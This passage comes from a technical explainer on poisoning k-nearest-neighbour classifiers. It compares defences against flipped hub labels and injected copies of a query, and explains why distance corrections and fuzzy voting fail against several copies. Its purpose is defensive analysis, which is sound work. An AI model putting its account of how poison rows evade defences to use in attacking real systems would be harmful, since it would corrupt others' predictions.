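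An attacker can delete a poison row after it has worked, and without a record of each prediction's context, nobody could then reproduce the decision or find out what caused it. Storing 2,400 rows for every prediction may take a lot of space, but saved versions of the table and a log of edits can serve the same purpose. Records may also deter insiders, who are well placed to carry out the attack because they have permission to write to the table.

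Ordinary accuracy monitoring is a poor substitute, because the copy attack hardly affects other predictions.

### Flipped hubs and copied queries

Distance corrections give little protection against copied queries. An exact copy is at distance zero from the query. Local scaling leaves that distance at zero, and mutual proximity gives the copy the highest possible score. Centring can rank another row above the copy, but rarely does in high dimensions. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian data, a typical query's centred dot product with its copy is about 100, and its largest with any of 10,000 other rows is usually around 40.

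The fuzzy vote may give some protection. In a well-populated region, the rows that have the copy as a neighbour have the true label, so a single copy would vote for that label. Around an isolated query there may be no such rows, and the method then uses the average record of rows with the copy's wrong label. Several copies also add wrong entries to one another's records. With five copies and k = 5, each gets four of these entries, which outweigh up to three correct ones. Tomašev and Buza tested flipped labels but not added rows, so this remains a prediction.

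| Defence | Against flipped hub labels | Against wrong copies of one query | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance corrections | Reduce the damage towards that of random flips | Almost no protection | Some hubs remain, and graph search may suffer |
| Fuzzy vote | Strong in tests with 30% wrong labels | May resist one copy but not several | Learns from labels that may be wrong |
| Relabelling by neighbours | Works if most nearby labels are right | May correct one copy, but several can confirm one another | Can spread a hub's wrong label |
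| Inspecting hubs first | Protects many votes per row inspected | Little or none | People's time |
| Duplicate check | None | Finds every exact copy | False alarms, and near-copies escape |
| Voting over subsets | Guarantees only against small numbers of flips | Limits exact copies to one vote | Less data for each model |
| Access control and records | Limit and trace label changes | Limit and trace added rows | Authorised insiders |

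Defences can also interfere with one another. If a distance correction makes all k-occurrences equal, inspecting a tenth of the rows secures only a tenth of the votes instead of half. An organisation that can inspect labels carefully may therefore prefer to keep its hubs and verify their labels.
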